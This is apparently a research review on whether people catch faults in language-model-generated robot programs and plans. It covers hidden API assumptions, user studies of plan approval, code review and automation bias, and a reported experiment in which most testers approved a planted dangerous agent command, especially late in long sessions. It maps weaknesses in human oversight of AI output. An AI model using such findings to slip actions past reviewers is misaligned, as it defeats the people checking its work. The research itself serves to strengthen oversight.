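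Older systems also had hidden assumptions. In the whiteboard experiments by Liang and colleagues, the `erase` function first fetched an eraser from a position the engineers had fixed in advance. If someone had moved the eraser, the generated program would have looked the same. Their tabletop robot could also handle only scenes in which each object was unique, because the system had no good way to track two identical blocks.

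High-level API functions, which bundle many operations together, make programs shorter but leave more of what the robot does outside the file. Fu and colleagues found that models succeeded more often with these functions. Programs that use basic functions are longer and include the geometry, such as converting a camera position into a robot position. On their real robots, Fu and colleagues supplied ready-made functions for these conversions because models sometimes made mistakes when they wrote their own. A reader could in principle find such a mistake, but only by checking the matrix algebra.

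#### In the scene

A reader can't tell from a line such as `get_object_pose("red cube")` which object the robot will pick out, because that depends on the camera and the detector. The detector's results can also depend on wording. MDETR, the detector that Liang and colleagues used for their tabletop robot, found blocks more reliably when the program used the word "square" than when it used "block", although "block" is the more natural word and would look better to a reader.

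In some BEHAVIOR-Spatial runs, the robot acted on the wrong target. The programs could use one model to point to an object in the camera image and another to answer questions about the scene. If the pointing model wrongly marks the third tool from the left, an otherwise correct program will send the hand to that tool. A reviewer would have to see the marked image to catch the mistake.

A robot's view of a scene can also change as it moves. In one of Fu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a wheeled robot had to find a radio and pick it up. The human-written program got within a metre of the radio in 88 per cent of trials but picked it up in only 36 per cent. One major reason was that the robot drove too close and lost sight of all or part of the radio. CaP-Agent0 picked it up more often, in 56 per cent of trials, because it moved the robot to get a better view.

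Reading the code would not have revealed most of the Infeasible failures in RoboInspector either, because the coordinates that made the motions impossible came from the cameras during the run. When such a coordinate is written in the program, as in the invented example above, anyone who knows the arm's reach can reject it.

#### Only in the motion

Programs usually specify where the hand should go and leave the path to other software. An arm can often put its hand in the same place with its elbow high or low, and a reader can't tell from a call to `goto_pose` which position the elbow will take. The elbow may hit a shelf on the way. It may also create a pinch point, a gap that closes as the arm moves and could trap someone's fingers.

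The software does not always prevent collisions. Fu and colleagues note that motion planners can check for them, but some of their own functions calculate only the joint angles for the final position and then move the joints directly towards those angles, so they list better collision avoidance as future work.

The code may also not show how fast the arm will move. If the program doesn't set a speed, the arm uses a default from elsewhere. Even a stated speed usually applies to the hand, and another part of the arm may move faster. Some grasping faults become obvious only when someone watches the robot. CaP-Agent0 once tried to pick up an apple and closed its gripper too high. A person saw this and told the system, and the next program worked. Because of faults like these, some systems run automatic critics on the execution trace, which records the robot's positions and speeds.

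### Two lines and an apple

All four kinds of evidence matter in one very short program. Liang and colleagues print it near the start of their paper, as the model's response to the instruction to move rightwards until the robot sees the apple:

```python
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

It is an illustration, not a finished product, and it reads almost like the instruction. Both lines still leave a lot open.

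The first line checks whether the detector finds an apple and repeats the second line as long as it finds none. The detector may match the word "apple" to a red ball or a picture on a box, and a single false detection ends the search. If the apple is in view at the start, the robot doesn't move, which is probably what the user wants.

The loop also depends on what `detect_object` returns, which the snippet doesn't show. It works if the function returns true or false. If the function returns a confidence score, Python would treat any nonzero score as true, so a score of 0.03 would end the search.

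The loop has no time or distance limit. If the robot never detects the apple, because someone has eaten it or the light is poor, the loop never ends. This is the only serious fault a reader can find without further information.

The second line sets a velocity of 0.1 along the y axis and zero along the other two, but gives no unit. If the unit is metres per second, a robot that misses the apple would travel 6 metres every minute. If 0.1 means a tenth of the robot's top speed, and that speed is 1.5 metres per second, it would travel 9 metres a minute. If the unit is centimetres per second, it would travel 6 centimetres a minute, slowly enough that the user would wonder whether it was working.

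The direction also depends on the API, as in the Coke can program. Positive y means right here but left in the API that Chen and colleagues document, so the same two lines would send their robot the wrong way.

Nothing after the loop tells the robot to stop. Whether it stops depends on what `set_velocity` does, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The function moves the robot for a short, fixed time and then halts it. The robot stops soon after it sees the apple.
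- The command stays in force until the next one. The robot sees the apple, the program ends, and the robot continues to the right.
- The command expires if the program doesn't renew it. The robot stops after a delay, at a distance that depends on the delay.

The paper continues the example with a faster search to the left for a banana. The user then asks the robot why it stopped moving, and the model's program makes it say that it stopped because it saw a banana. The question and answer both imply that the robot stopped, but none of the printed code contains a stop command. The spoken explanation isn't evidence that it stopped, because the model wrote it as fixed text and the program didn't measure the robot's speed.

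The detector's speed adds another uncertainty. If the robot keeps its velocity while `detect_object` examines an image, and this takes half a second, it may travel 5 centimetres past the point where the apple came into view. Some simulators would not show this overshoot, including the one that Chen and colleagues used, which pauses the robot while a program waits for its perception tools.

Finally, neither line checks for obstacles, so the program would run the same way if there were a table edge, a stair or a person to the robot's right. A safety-rated speed limit in the robot's controller might make a collision less harmful, but the robot would still move towards the obstacle.

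A reviewer could ask for a version like this one:

```python
start = clock()
try:
    while not detect_object("apple"):
        if clock() - start > 10:
            break
        robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
finally:
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)
```

The program now times out after about ten seconds, or about one metre of travel if the speed is in metres per second. The `finally` block sends a stop command even if the detector fails with an error. The engineers would have to provide the `clock` function, because the static check in Code as Policies rejects the import statement that Python normally needs to read the time.

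This version fixes the two faults that a reader can see, but it doesn't settle the unit, the direction or the obstacles. The time limit also works only if `detect_object` returns. If the detector hangs, the program never gets back to the line that checks the clock, and a robot that keeps its last velocity would continue to move.

An automatic screen could miss the fault in the apple program. Chen and colleagues tested practice programs on a mock version of their API before running them. They rejected programs that raised an error, never moved, called the perception tools 100 times in a row without moving, or made no call for 20 seconds. They accepted programs that were still running when the test ended after 60 seconds or 500 calls. A loop like the one in the apple program would pass because it commands a movement on every iteration.

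### One velocity message in ROS

In ROS, even more of the meaning is outside the file. Chen and Huang found programs that forgot to initialise the ROS node, and a reader can see that because a line is missing. The following node has no such mistake. It sends a single velocity message and exits:

```python
import rclpy
from geometry_msgs.msg import Twist

rclpy.init()
node = rclpy.create_node("nudge")
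pub = node.create_publisher(Twist, "cmd_vel", 10)

msg = Twist()
msg.linear.x = 0.2
pub.publish(msg)
```

Whether the robot moves forward a little, as the name suggests, depends on at least four things that aren't in the file.

The first is the unit. ROS expresses speeds in metres per second by convention, but the message contains only the number. The driver, the program that controls the motors, may scale that number or cap it.

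A reader may not be able to tell which coordinate frame a velocity command uses, because a `Twist` message has no field that names one. A driver for a wheeled robot normally treats x as the robot's forward direction. A driver for an arm might use the x direction of the base or of the tool, and these directions change relative to each other as the arm turns.

Whoever starts a ROS node can also replace one topic name with another, which is called remapping. For example, a launch file can redirect everything this node publishes on `cmd_vel` to `/forklift/cmd_vel`. The program would then move a different machine, even though its code would still contain `cmd_vel`.

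The last is the driver's timeout. Many drivers stop the robot if they receive no new command within a set time. With a timeout of half a second, the robot in this example would move about 10 centimetres. Without one, it could continue at 0.2 metres per second after the program had ended. The robot might also not move at all, because a node that publishes immediately after starting may send its message before the driver has connected.

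A reviewer therefore needs the launch file and the driver's settings as well as the program. ROS can also list which nodes are connected to a topic, which would reveal the forklift. But that list describes the system only at the moment of the check, and the next launch may use different settings.

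## Do people catch the errors in generated robot plans and programs?

Some faults are visible in the text of a robot program, but readers may still miss them. To measure how often readers catch them, researchers would have to mix sound programs with programs that contain known faults and count which ones people reject. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this for robot code, with either novices or experts. The closest evidence comes from people who judged written plans, people who could refuse a robot's next action, and people who checked ordinary software.

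### Studies of robot programs

People catch some errors in generated robot programs, but nobody knows how many they miss. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (2021) notes that checking a program is often the user's responsibility, even when the system generated it automatically. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (2024), people viewed a robot program as a series of steps. Some noticed that the steps differed from what they wanted, and revised the program or started again, but the study did not count the errors people missed. The user study in *RoboCritics* included people who worked without automatic critics, but it compared the quality of their programs and does not report what share of errors they caught.

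The researchers behind *Robo-Instruct* (2024), a system that tests generated robot programs in a simulated environment, present four invalid programs. They consider three of them easy for a person to recognise as flawed. The other fails only when the robot has more than two rooms to visit. A program with the same fault might look like this:

```python
for room in rooms:
    go_to(room)
    pick_up("toy")
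    go_to("living room")
    if not is_in_room("toy"):
        put_down("toy")
```

The robot takes the first toy to the living room, finds no other toy there and puts the first one down. It then fetches a second toy, but keeps hold of it because the living room now contains the first. In the third room it tries to pick up another toy, and the program fails because the robot can carry only one thing at a time. Each line looks sensible, and a reader has to follow the loop three times to see the problem. The researchers are probably right that people would struggle to spot this error, but they base that on their own judgement rather than on tests with readers.

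### Accepting and rejecting a robot's plans

The most direct measurement comes from *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 people recruited online were asked to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The robot has two grippers, each able to hold one ball. Participants read the plans in ordinary language and earned a bonus for correct decisions.

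An example of the language model's output in the paper's appendix shows what such a plan looks like. Balls 1 and 3 start in room 1 with the robot, ball 2 is in room 3, and ball 4 is in room 2. The goal is to have ball 1 in room 1, balls 2 and 3 in room 2, and ball 4 in room 4. The plan, slightly shortened, is:

1. Pick up ball 3 with the left gripper.
2. Move to room 2.
3. Pick up ball 4 with the right gripper.
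4. Drop ball 3.
5. Move to room 3.
6. Pick up ball 2 with the left gripper.
7. Move to room 2.
8. Drop ball 2.
9. Move to room 4.
10. Drop ball 4.

This plan is correct because the robot can carry out every step and each ball ends up in the right room. If the goal had put ball 1 in room 2 as well, the same ten steps would still be possible, but ball 1 would never leave room 1. A reviewer who checks only whether each step is possible would approve the plan in both cases. A reviewer would find the fault by checking where each ball in the goal ends up.

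Each participant judged eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was Fast Downward, the conventional planning program that the ROS 2 arm also used. The other three were versions of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI.

| Planner | Correct plans | What participants saw before they decided | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | All | The plan | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | Half | The plan | 1.52 |
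| GPT-4o with explanation | Half | The plan, whether it was right, and why | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with refinement | Half | The plan and a revised version | 1.38 |

Participants judged 76 per cent of plain GPT-4o's plans correctly, for a score of 1.52, which is better than the average of 1.0 expected from guessing. But the score combines two abilities, rejecting wrong plans and accepting right ones. When half the plans are wrong, a score of 1.52 puts the detection rate 52 percentage points above the false alarm rate. Participants could have caught 52 per cent of the wrong plans without rejecting any good ones, or caught all the wrong plans and rejected 48 per cent of the good ones.

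All of Fast Downward's plans were correct, so every mistake that participants made with them was a false alarm, and this happened in 12 per cent of judgements. If participants rejected GPT-4o's correct plans equally often, they caught about 64 per cent of its wrong ones. This estimate rests on only about 60 judgements per planner. It also assumes that participants were equally suspicious of both planners, which may be untrue because the researchers told them after each decision whether the plan had been right.

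Chen and colleagues take the gap between 1.76 and 1.52 as evidence that people judge plans better when the planner is correct more often. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The scoring also favours a perfect planner, because a participant who accepted every plan without reading it would score 2 with Fast Downward and 1 with GPT-4o.

In the condition with explanations, which scored 1.76, participants decided after the explanation had told them whether the plan was right. For a wrong plan, the text named the mistake, such as a ball that the robot had failed to move. The improvement over plain GPT-4o was significant (p = 0.020), but it shows only that most people believed a correct verdict, not that explanations help people find errors. About one judgement in eight still went against the verdict. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, whereas a model's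 own explanation could be as wrong as its plan.

With refinement, participants chose one of two highlighted lines, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. They then judged the new version, which could still be wrong. Their score of 1.38 was lower than 1.52, but not significantly (p = 0.285), so the study doesn't show whether refinement affected their judgement. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the planner would correct itself and therefore read the revised plan less critically. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 with refinement and 3.85 with plain GPT-4o, but this difference was not significant either.

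The estimate of 64 per cent could be too high or too low for robot code. Robotics engineers might do better than people recruited online. But these participants could see the starting positions, the goal and every step, and they did not have to interpret camera data, check units or know how a function worked.

### When a sound plan still goes wrong

A much larger study tested people who supervised software assistants, not robots. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo first wrote a plan for each task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. The original plans were sound for three tasks and flawed for three.

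The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan before execution and whether they could approve or correct each action during it. Each of the four combinations had 60 to 64 participants.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit saw the same plans, so their answers are a crude test of whether people catch errors.

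| Task | Original plan | Participants who distrusted it, in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11% and 20% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 21% and 11% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 10% and 3% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 6% and 3% |
| Book flights | Sound | 13% and 16% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 19% and 19% |

The average is about 13 per cent for both the flawed and the sound plans, so these people's distrust did not indicate which plans were flawed.

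That may be a little unfair to the participants. Distrusting a plan isn't the same as vetoing it, and a flawed plan sometimes worked. The assistant completed the credit card task in more than 70 per cent of runs with the original plan, so people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome. In these two groups, however, the currency plan failed every time, yet at least 80 per cent of participants trusted it. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. To notice this, a reader had to know how the assistant would carry out the plan. Similarly, a reader has to know how a robot's API works to notice the faults in a program that depend on it.

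Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly, raising its success rate from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent. But the average quality of all three sound plans fell. For the alarm task, success rates were 89 and 95 per cent in the groups that couldn't edit and 75 and 82 per cent in the groups that could. People who wrongly suspect a good plan may replace it with a worse one, and this harm from false alarms wouldn't show up if they could only veto plans.

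Checking each action during execution helped most with the trip task. The assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct this succeeded in 22 or 23 per cent of cases, compared with 3 or 6 per cent for people who couldn't. Across all six tasks, the group involved in both planning and execution completed 56 per cent, and the group involved in neither completed 54 per cent. Involvement increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, and it did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brought more consistent benefits than involvement in planning.

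Their failure analysis shows why approving a plan doesn't ensure that the assistant will carry it out correctly. In 717 cases the assistant started from a plan with the researchers' top rating, and 235 of these (33 per cent) still ended in a wrong result. In about half of the failures, the assistant chose the right action but gave it a wrong value, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action for some step.

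The 33 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to other systems, because it pools all four groups, including people who could correct the actions, and most of the failures probably come from the trip. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, the published success rates imply about 125 failures with a top-rated plan, about 108 of them on the trip. Still, any robot that turns an approved plan into code or function calls, including the ROS 2 arm, has the same gap.

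### Letting a robot pass the knife

Sometimes a person can refuse a robot's next action but can judge it only by the robot's past actions. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) created this situation with a robot arm that passed dirty kitchen utensils to someone at a sink. For safety, the 65 participants watched videos of each handover instead of working with the robot in person. They chose whether to let the robot pass the next utensil or fetch it themselves.

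Participants gained a point if the robot offered them the clean handle and lost a point if it offered the dirty end. Fetching the utensil earned no points. They didn't know that the robot would always drop the knife, which lost them ten points.

In one group, the robot passed a spatula, a whisk and scissors without any deliberate mistakes, then offered to pass the knife, and 21 of 33 people let it do so. In the other group, the robot followed a plan based on a language model's predictions of how people would react. If a participant had let it pass the spatula and the whisk, it deliberately offered the scissors by the wrong end. In this group, 9 of 32 people let it pass the knife.

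The comparison between whole groups understates the effect of the deliberate failure, because only 20 of the 32 people saw it. Of those 20, 18 fetched the knife themselves, compared with one of the 15 people in the other group who had seen the robot pass the scissors properly. Five people never saw the deliberate failure because they had fetched the whisk themselves. The planning software predicted that they would refuse the knife too, so the robot offered it next, and all five accepted. They explained that the knife's handle was more like that of the spatula, which the robot had passed successfully.

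These explanations are sensible, but the robot's record with other utensils did not show how it would handle the knife. An operator who approves a new program because the last twenty worked may make the same mistake.

The experiment doesn't show that a failure makes people better at telling good actions from bad ones. The knife handover was going to fail for every participant, so refusing it was correct even for someone who would have refused anything after the scissors. To distinguish these people from those who had good reasons to worry about the knife, Zhang and Soh would have needed to count how many also refused another utensil that the robot could pass safely.

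### Hidden faults in ordinary Python

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary software, is the closest model for the missing robot study. Its 36 participants were asked to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but violated a less obvious requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs, and question the agent.

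Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39 per cent. The rate was 17 per cent for beginners, 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 57 per cent for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. It also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the choice of faults may matter as much as the choice of people. These figures could slightly understate detection, because a fault that someone noticed but failed to fix counted as a miss.

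Participants were usually confident even when they missed a fault. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of that difference must be the time it took to make the repair, so it doesn't prove that slower reading would have caught more faults.

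Dissanayake and colleagues also included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the results suggest that the caution people showed after the scissors might not last long.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Researchers put bugs into the code that an AI system generated for 917 students, and almost 90 per cent of the 2,636 sessions ended in success. But that figure measures how often students ended up with a working program, not how often they detected the bugs. An operator who approves a robot program may have only one chance to find the fault before the arm moves.

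### How many faulty programs pass review

The detection rate alone doesn't tell an operator how safe an approved program is. That also depends on how many programs were faulty to begin with and how many sound ones the reviewer rejects. Let p be the share of generated programs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The faulty share of approved programs is then:

```
          p(1 − d)
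─────────────────────────────
 p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)
```

The top line is the share of all programs that are faulty and get through. The bottom line adds the sound programs that get through.

In an illustrative case, 20 per cent of 1,000 programs are faulty (p = 0.2), and the reviewer rejects 70 per cent of the faulty programs (d = 0.7) and 10 per cent of the sound ones (f = 0.1). The reviewer therefore rejects 140 of the 200 faulty programs and 80 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 780 approved programs, 60 are faulty, or about 7.7 per cent.

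Now suppose only 2 per cent of a better model's programs are faulty, while the reviewer stays the same. The reviewer approves 6 of the 20 faulty programs and 882 of the 980 sound ones, so about 0.7 per cent of the approved programs are faulty. To get the same result with the weaker model, the reviewer would have to catch nearly 98 per cent of its faulty programs.

The reviewer's rejections are also less likely to be correct with the better model. With the weaker model, 140 of 220 rejections are correct, compared with 14 of 112 with the better one. When seven out of eight rejections are wrong, the reviewer may become reluctant to object, or colleagues may stop listening.

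The next table applies the formula to detection rates from the studies above, to show what those rates would mean if they carried over to robot programs. The studies differ too much to be ranked. The false alarm rate for the Python study is an assumption.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faulty share of approved programs, if 20% are faulty at first | If 2% are faulty at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
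| No review | – | – | 20% | 2% |
| Illustrative values | 70% | 10% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Gripper plans (rough estimate) | 64% | 12% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Hidden Python faults | 39% | 10% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| Distrust of assistants' plans | 13% | 13% | 20% | 2% |

Review achieves nothing when a reviewer rejects sound and faulty programs at the same rate, as in the last row. This is true however high that rate is, so a high rejection rate is not evidence of careful review.

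The value of d depends on the faults as well as the reviewer, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the reviewer. In the VoxPoser runs by Ying and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 65 per cent of the time, mostly with faults visible in the code, and DeepSeek-V3 failed 24 per cent of the time, mostly with faults that weren't visible in the code. A reviewer who rejected 90 per cent of the programs with visible faults and 10 per cent of all the others would catch 76 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's faulty programs but only 28 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's. Review would cut the faulty share from 65 to 34 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 24 to 20 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

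The formula also doesn't distinguish between a robot that stops with an error message and one that hits a shelf with its elbow. An operator who cares mostly about injuries would need separate values of p and d for dangerous faults, and no study has measured that value of d for robot code.

### What a study of robot code would measure

A useful experiment would ask robotics engineers and novices to accept or reject the same set of robot programs, some sound and some with planted faults. For each program, the researchers would record:

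- whether the reviewer accepted it, before anyone revealed the answer
- which fault the reviewer named, since a person can reject a faulty program for the wrong reason
- how long the decision took and how confident the reviewer was
- what the reviewer had besides the code, such as API documentation, camera images or a simulated run.

Detection rates would need to be measured separately depending on whether the evidence of an error is in the program text, the API, the scene or the motion. A single average would not distinguish a reviewer who can't read code from one who read it well but never saw the camera image.

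In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), researchers gave 28 people the same faulty code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but told only some of them that a language model had written it. A robot study could use the same comparison to test whether people read a machine's code more suspiciously than a colleague's.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, put errors (a wrong step, a missing step and some irrelevant steps) into AI plans for writing tasks and had 214 people review them. The researchers tested questions that made people think before giving a final judgement. Asking which assumption lay behind a step reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental workload, but participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step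 changed or failed. In a robot study, researchers could therefore recommend a less effective aid if they only asked reviewers which one they preferred.

Deciding which programs count as faulty would be harder than in ordinary software, because the same robot program can succeed in one run and fail in the next, as the BEHAVIOR-Spatial tests showed. The researchers would have to run every program many times and choose a threshold, such as one failure in 100 runs, or ask reviewers to estimate the failure rate instead of answering yes or no.

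The experiment would be a manageable size if faults were common. To measure a detection rate of about 70 per cent to within 10 percentage points, researchers need roughly 80 judgements of faulty programs for each combination of evidence type and reviewer group. Testing four kinds of evidence with two groups of reviewers would therefore take 640 judgements. If half the programs were faulty, 32 people could provide these by reviewing 40 programs each. A careful study would recruit more people, because judgements by the same person are not fully independent. If only 2 per cent of programs were faulty, as might happen with a good model, the same precision would take 32,000 reviews. Researchers would almost certainly choose the smaller experiment, which could overestimate how often faults are caught by an operator who sees one faulty program a month and has stopped expecting them.

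## What does research on code review and automation add?

Researchers know more about how people check ordinary software than about how they check robot programs. Even for ordinary software, few studies have human experts evaluate code from language models, as Szych and Schwerk (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*. The findings are still useful because policy code is usually Python too and comes from similar models. But ordinary software rarely moves anything, so each result needs to be checked before anyone applies it to a robot.

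### Longer looks at code labelled as machine-written

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read code more suspiciously if they know that a machine wrote it. The participants were 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations in Europe, with an average of seven years in the industry. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

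People had written all of the code, which came from two open-source projects, in versions older than ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers chose seven passages, from 2 to 25 lines long, and showed each one to some participants with a label attributing it to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool, and to others without the label. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Any difference in how people read a passage would therefore come from the label.

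The researchers measured fixations and saccades. A fixation is when the eyes rest on one point for more than a fifth of a second, and total fixation time indicates how long someone spent processing a passage. A saccade is the eyes' jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at labelled code for longer, though the label made little difference on the shortest passages. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60 per cent) more on a more complex passage of 25 lines. Their eye jumps stayed the same length throughout, so by this measure they didn't read labelled code more thoroughly, although many said in interviews that they had.

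Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the prompt. Fourteen used it in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or to understand what the code was for. Twelve participants also changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for logical errors.

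Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed and didn't score which faults people found. The experiment therefore measured attention, and it doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped anyone find a fault.

The label may matter less for robots, because the operator of a system like Code as Policies knows that a model wrote every program and sees no human-written code alongside it to compare. Using the prompt probably carries over better, for example to catch invented measurements like those in Chen and Huang's experiment.

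Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people put extra effort into reviewing AI-generated code. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be more suspicious of AI-generated code, or the code may have needed more correction.

### How many faults programmers find

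*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people detect models' mistakes. The 86 participants could all read Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw a series of short functions, each paired with an assertion written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Participants had to assume that the function was correct and judge whether the assertion was correct. The wrong assertions were mistakes the models had actually made.

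One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion, in a simplified form, was:

```python
assert ret == sorted(v for v in l1 if v in l2)
```

Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1. The wrong assertion computes an answer from the first list, gets two 1s and stops the program. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92 per cent accepted the right one.

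Across all the functions, participants rejected 49 per cent of the wrong assertions and 26 per cent of the correct ones. If 20 per cent of a robot's programs were faulty, a reviewer who rejected programs at these rates would reduce the faulty share to about 15 per cent of those accepted, but would also reject about a quarter of the sound programs. Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they missed.

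Robot programs can also contain assertions, for example to stop an arm if its gripper is too far from a cup. All the wrong assertions in this experiment could fail on a correct result. On a robot, such a failure would interrupt a correct program, perhaps while the arm was holding something.

Professionals who reviewed whole programs did about as well. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in Python and Java programs of 75 to 528 lines, which came with tests, and asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience to review them. Working by hand, the developers found a median of 50 per cent of the issues. But most of the issues were maintenance problems, such as duplicated code, and the developers might have done better or worse on faults that change what a program does.

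People who can't read code are less able to review it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of eight data analyses by a language model. The researchers made sure the explanations matched the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to the three who did best. Participants still caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, half of the participants noticed that the model had tested only a price of $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

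| Study | Reviewers | What they judged | Share of faults found | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Single assertions by a model | 49% | None found |
| Tufano and colleagues | 29 professionals | Small human-written programs | 50% (median) | None found for years of programming |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Python code by an agent | 39% | 17% for beginners, 57% for advanced programmers |
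| Virk and Liu | 10 non-programmers | Explanations of generated code | No flaw found consistently | Not tested |

Only Dissanayake and colleagues found a large gap between experts and novices, and both of those groups were very small. The other two studies of programmers included few or no real novices, so they don't show that a beginner would do as well as an expert. They do suggest that another five years of programming may not help an experienced reviewer much.

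Knowledge of robots might matter more than knowledge of Python, but none of these studies tested this. The marketing professionals are a reason for caution, because most of them missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored holidays, although they knew far more about sales than about data analysis. They also noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. A robotics engineer who knows that a moving base needs a stop command could still fail to notice that a program lacks one.

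### When an automatic review comes first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Tufano and colleagues measured it by giving developers a ChatGPT review to start from. On average, that review listed 42 per cent of the planted issues. If the developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, the same share they found when working by hand, they would have reached about 71 per cent. Their median was 50 per cent, the same as without the review.

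The issues that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, which would explain some of the shortfall. But the developers also searched less widely when they started from ChatGPT's review. Between them, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 when they wrote their reviews by hand. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments. They saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

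In a third arrangement, the researchers wrote a complete list of the planted issues and presented it to developers as an automated review. The developers usually kept the whole list. People can evidently make good use of an accurate review, but problems arise when the review is incomplete and they don't look for the issues it missed.

Automatic reviewers have improved since then. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one caught 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had found before a change went into the shared code, and 64.2 per cent of those that people had found only afterwards. This makes the automatic review more valuable, but a human reviewer who has learned that it is usually right has even less reason to look further. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after people have submitted their own comments. A robot interface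 could do the same with its warnings, though reviews would take somewhat longer.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an insecure method of protecting data, to 76 people. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame their reliance on its advice. The evidence on whether AI assistants make code less secure is mixed. In another experiment on the same list, with 47 participants, developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks and rated it as more secure. A third experiment, with 58 participants, found only marginal differences. A notice that generated code may contain errors, like the one in WAGO's manual, is probably worth having but shouldn't count as a safeguard.

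### One dangerous command in a long session

People tend to lose attention during long, monotonous checks and to miss things they rarely see. Both problems affect an operator who approves sound programs all day and gets a dangerous one once a month.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large experiment on human review of commands from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent, without telling them which part of their behaviour it was studying. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

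Fading attention may explain only part of the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. The experiment also had no group that often saw dangerous commands, so it can't show how much their rarity contributed.

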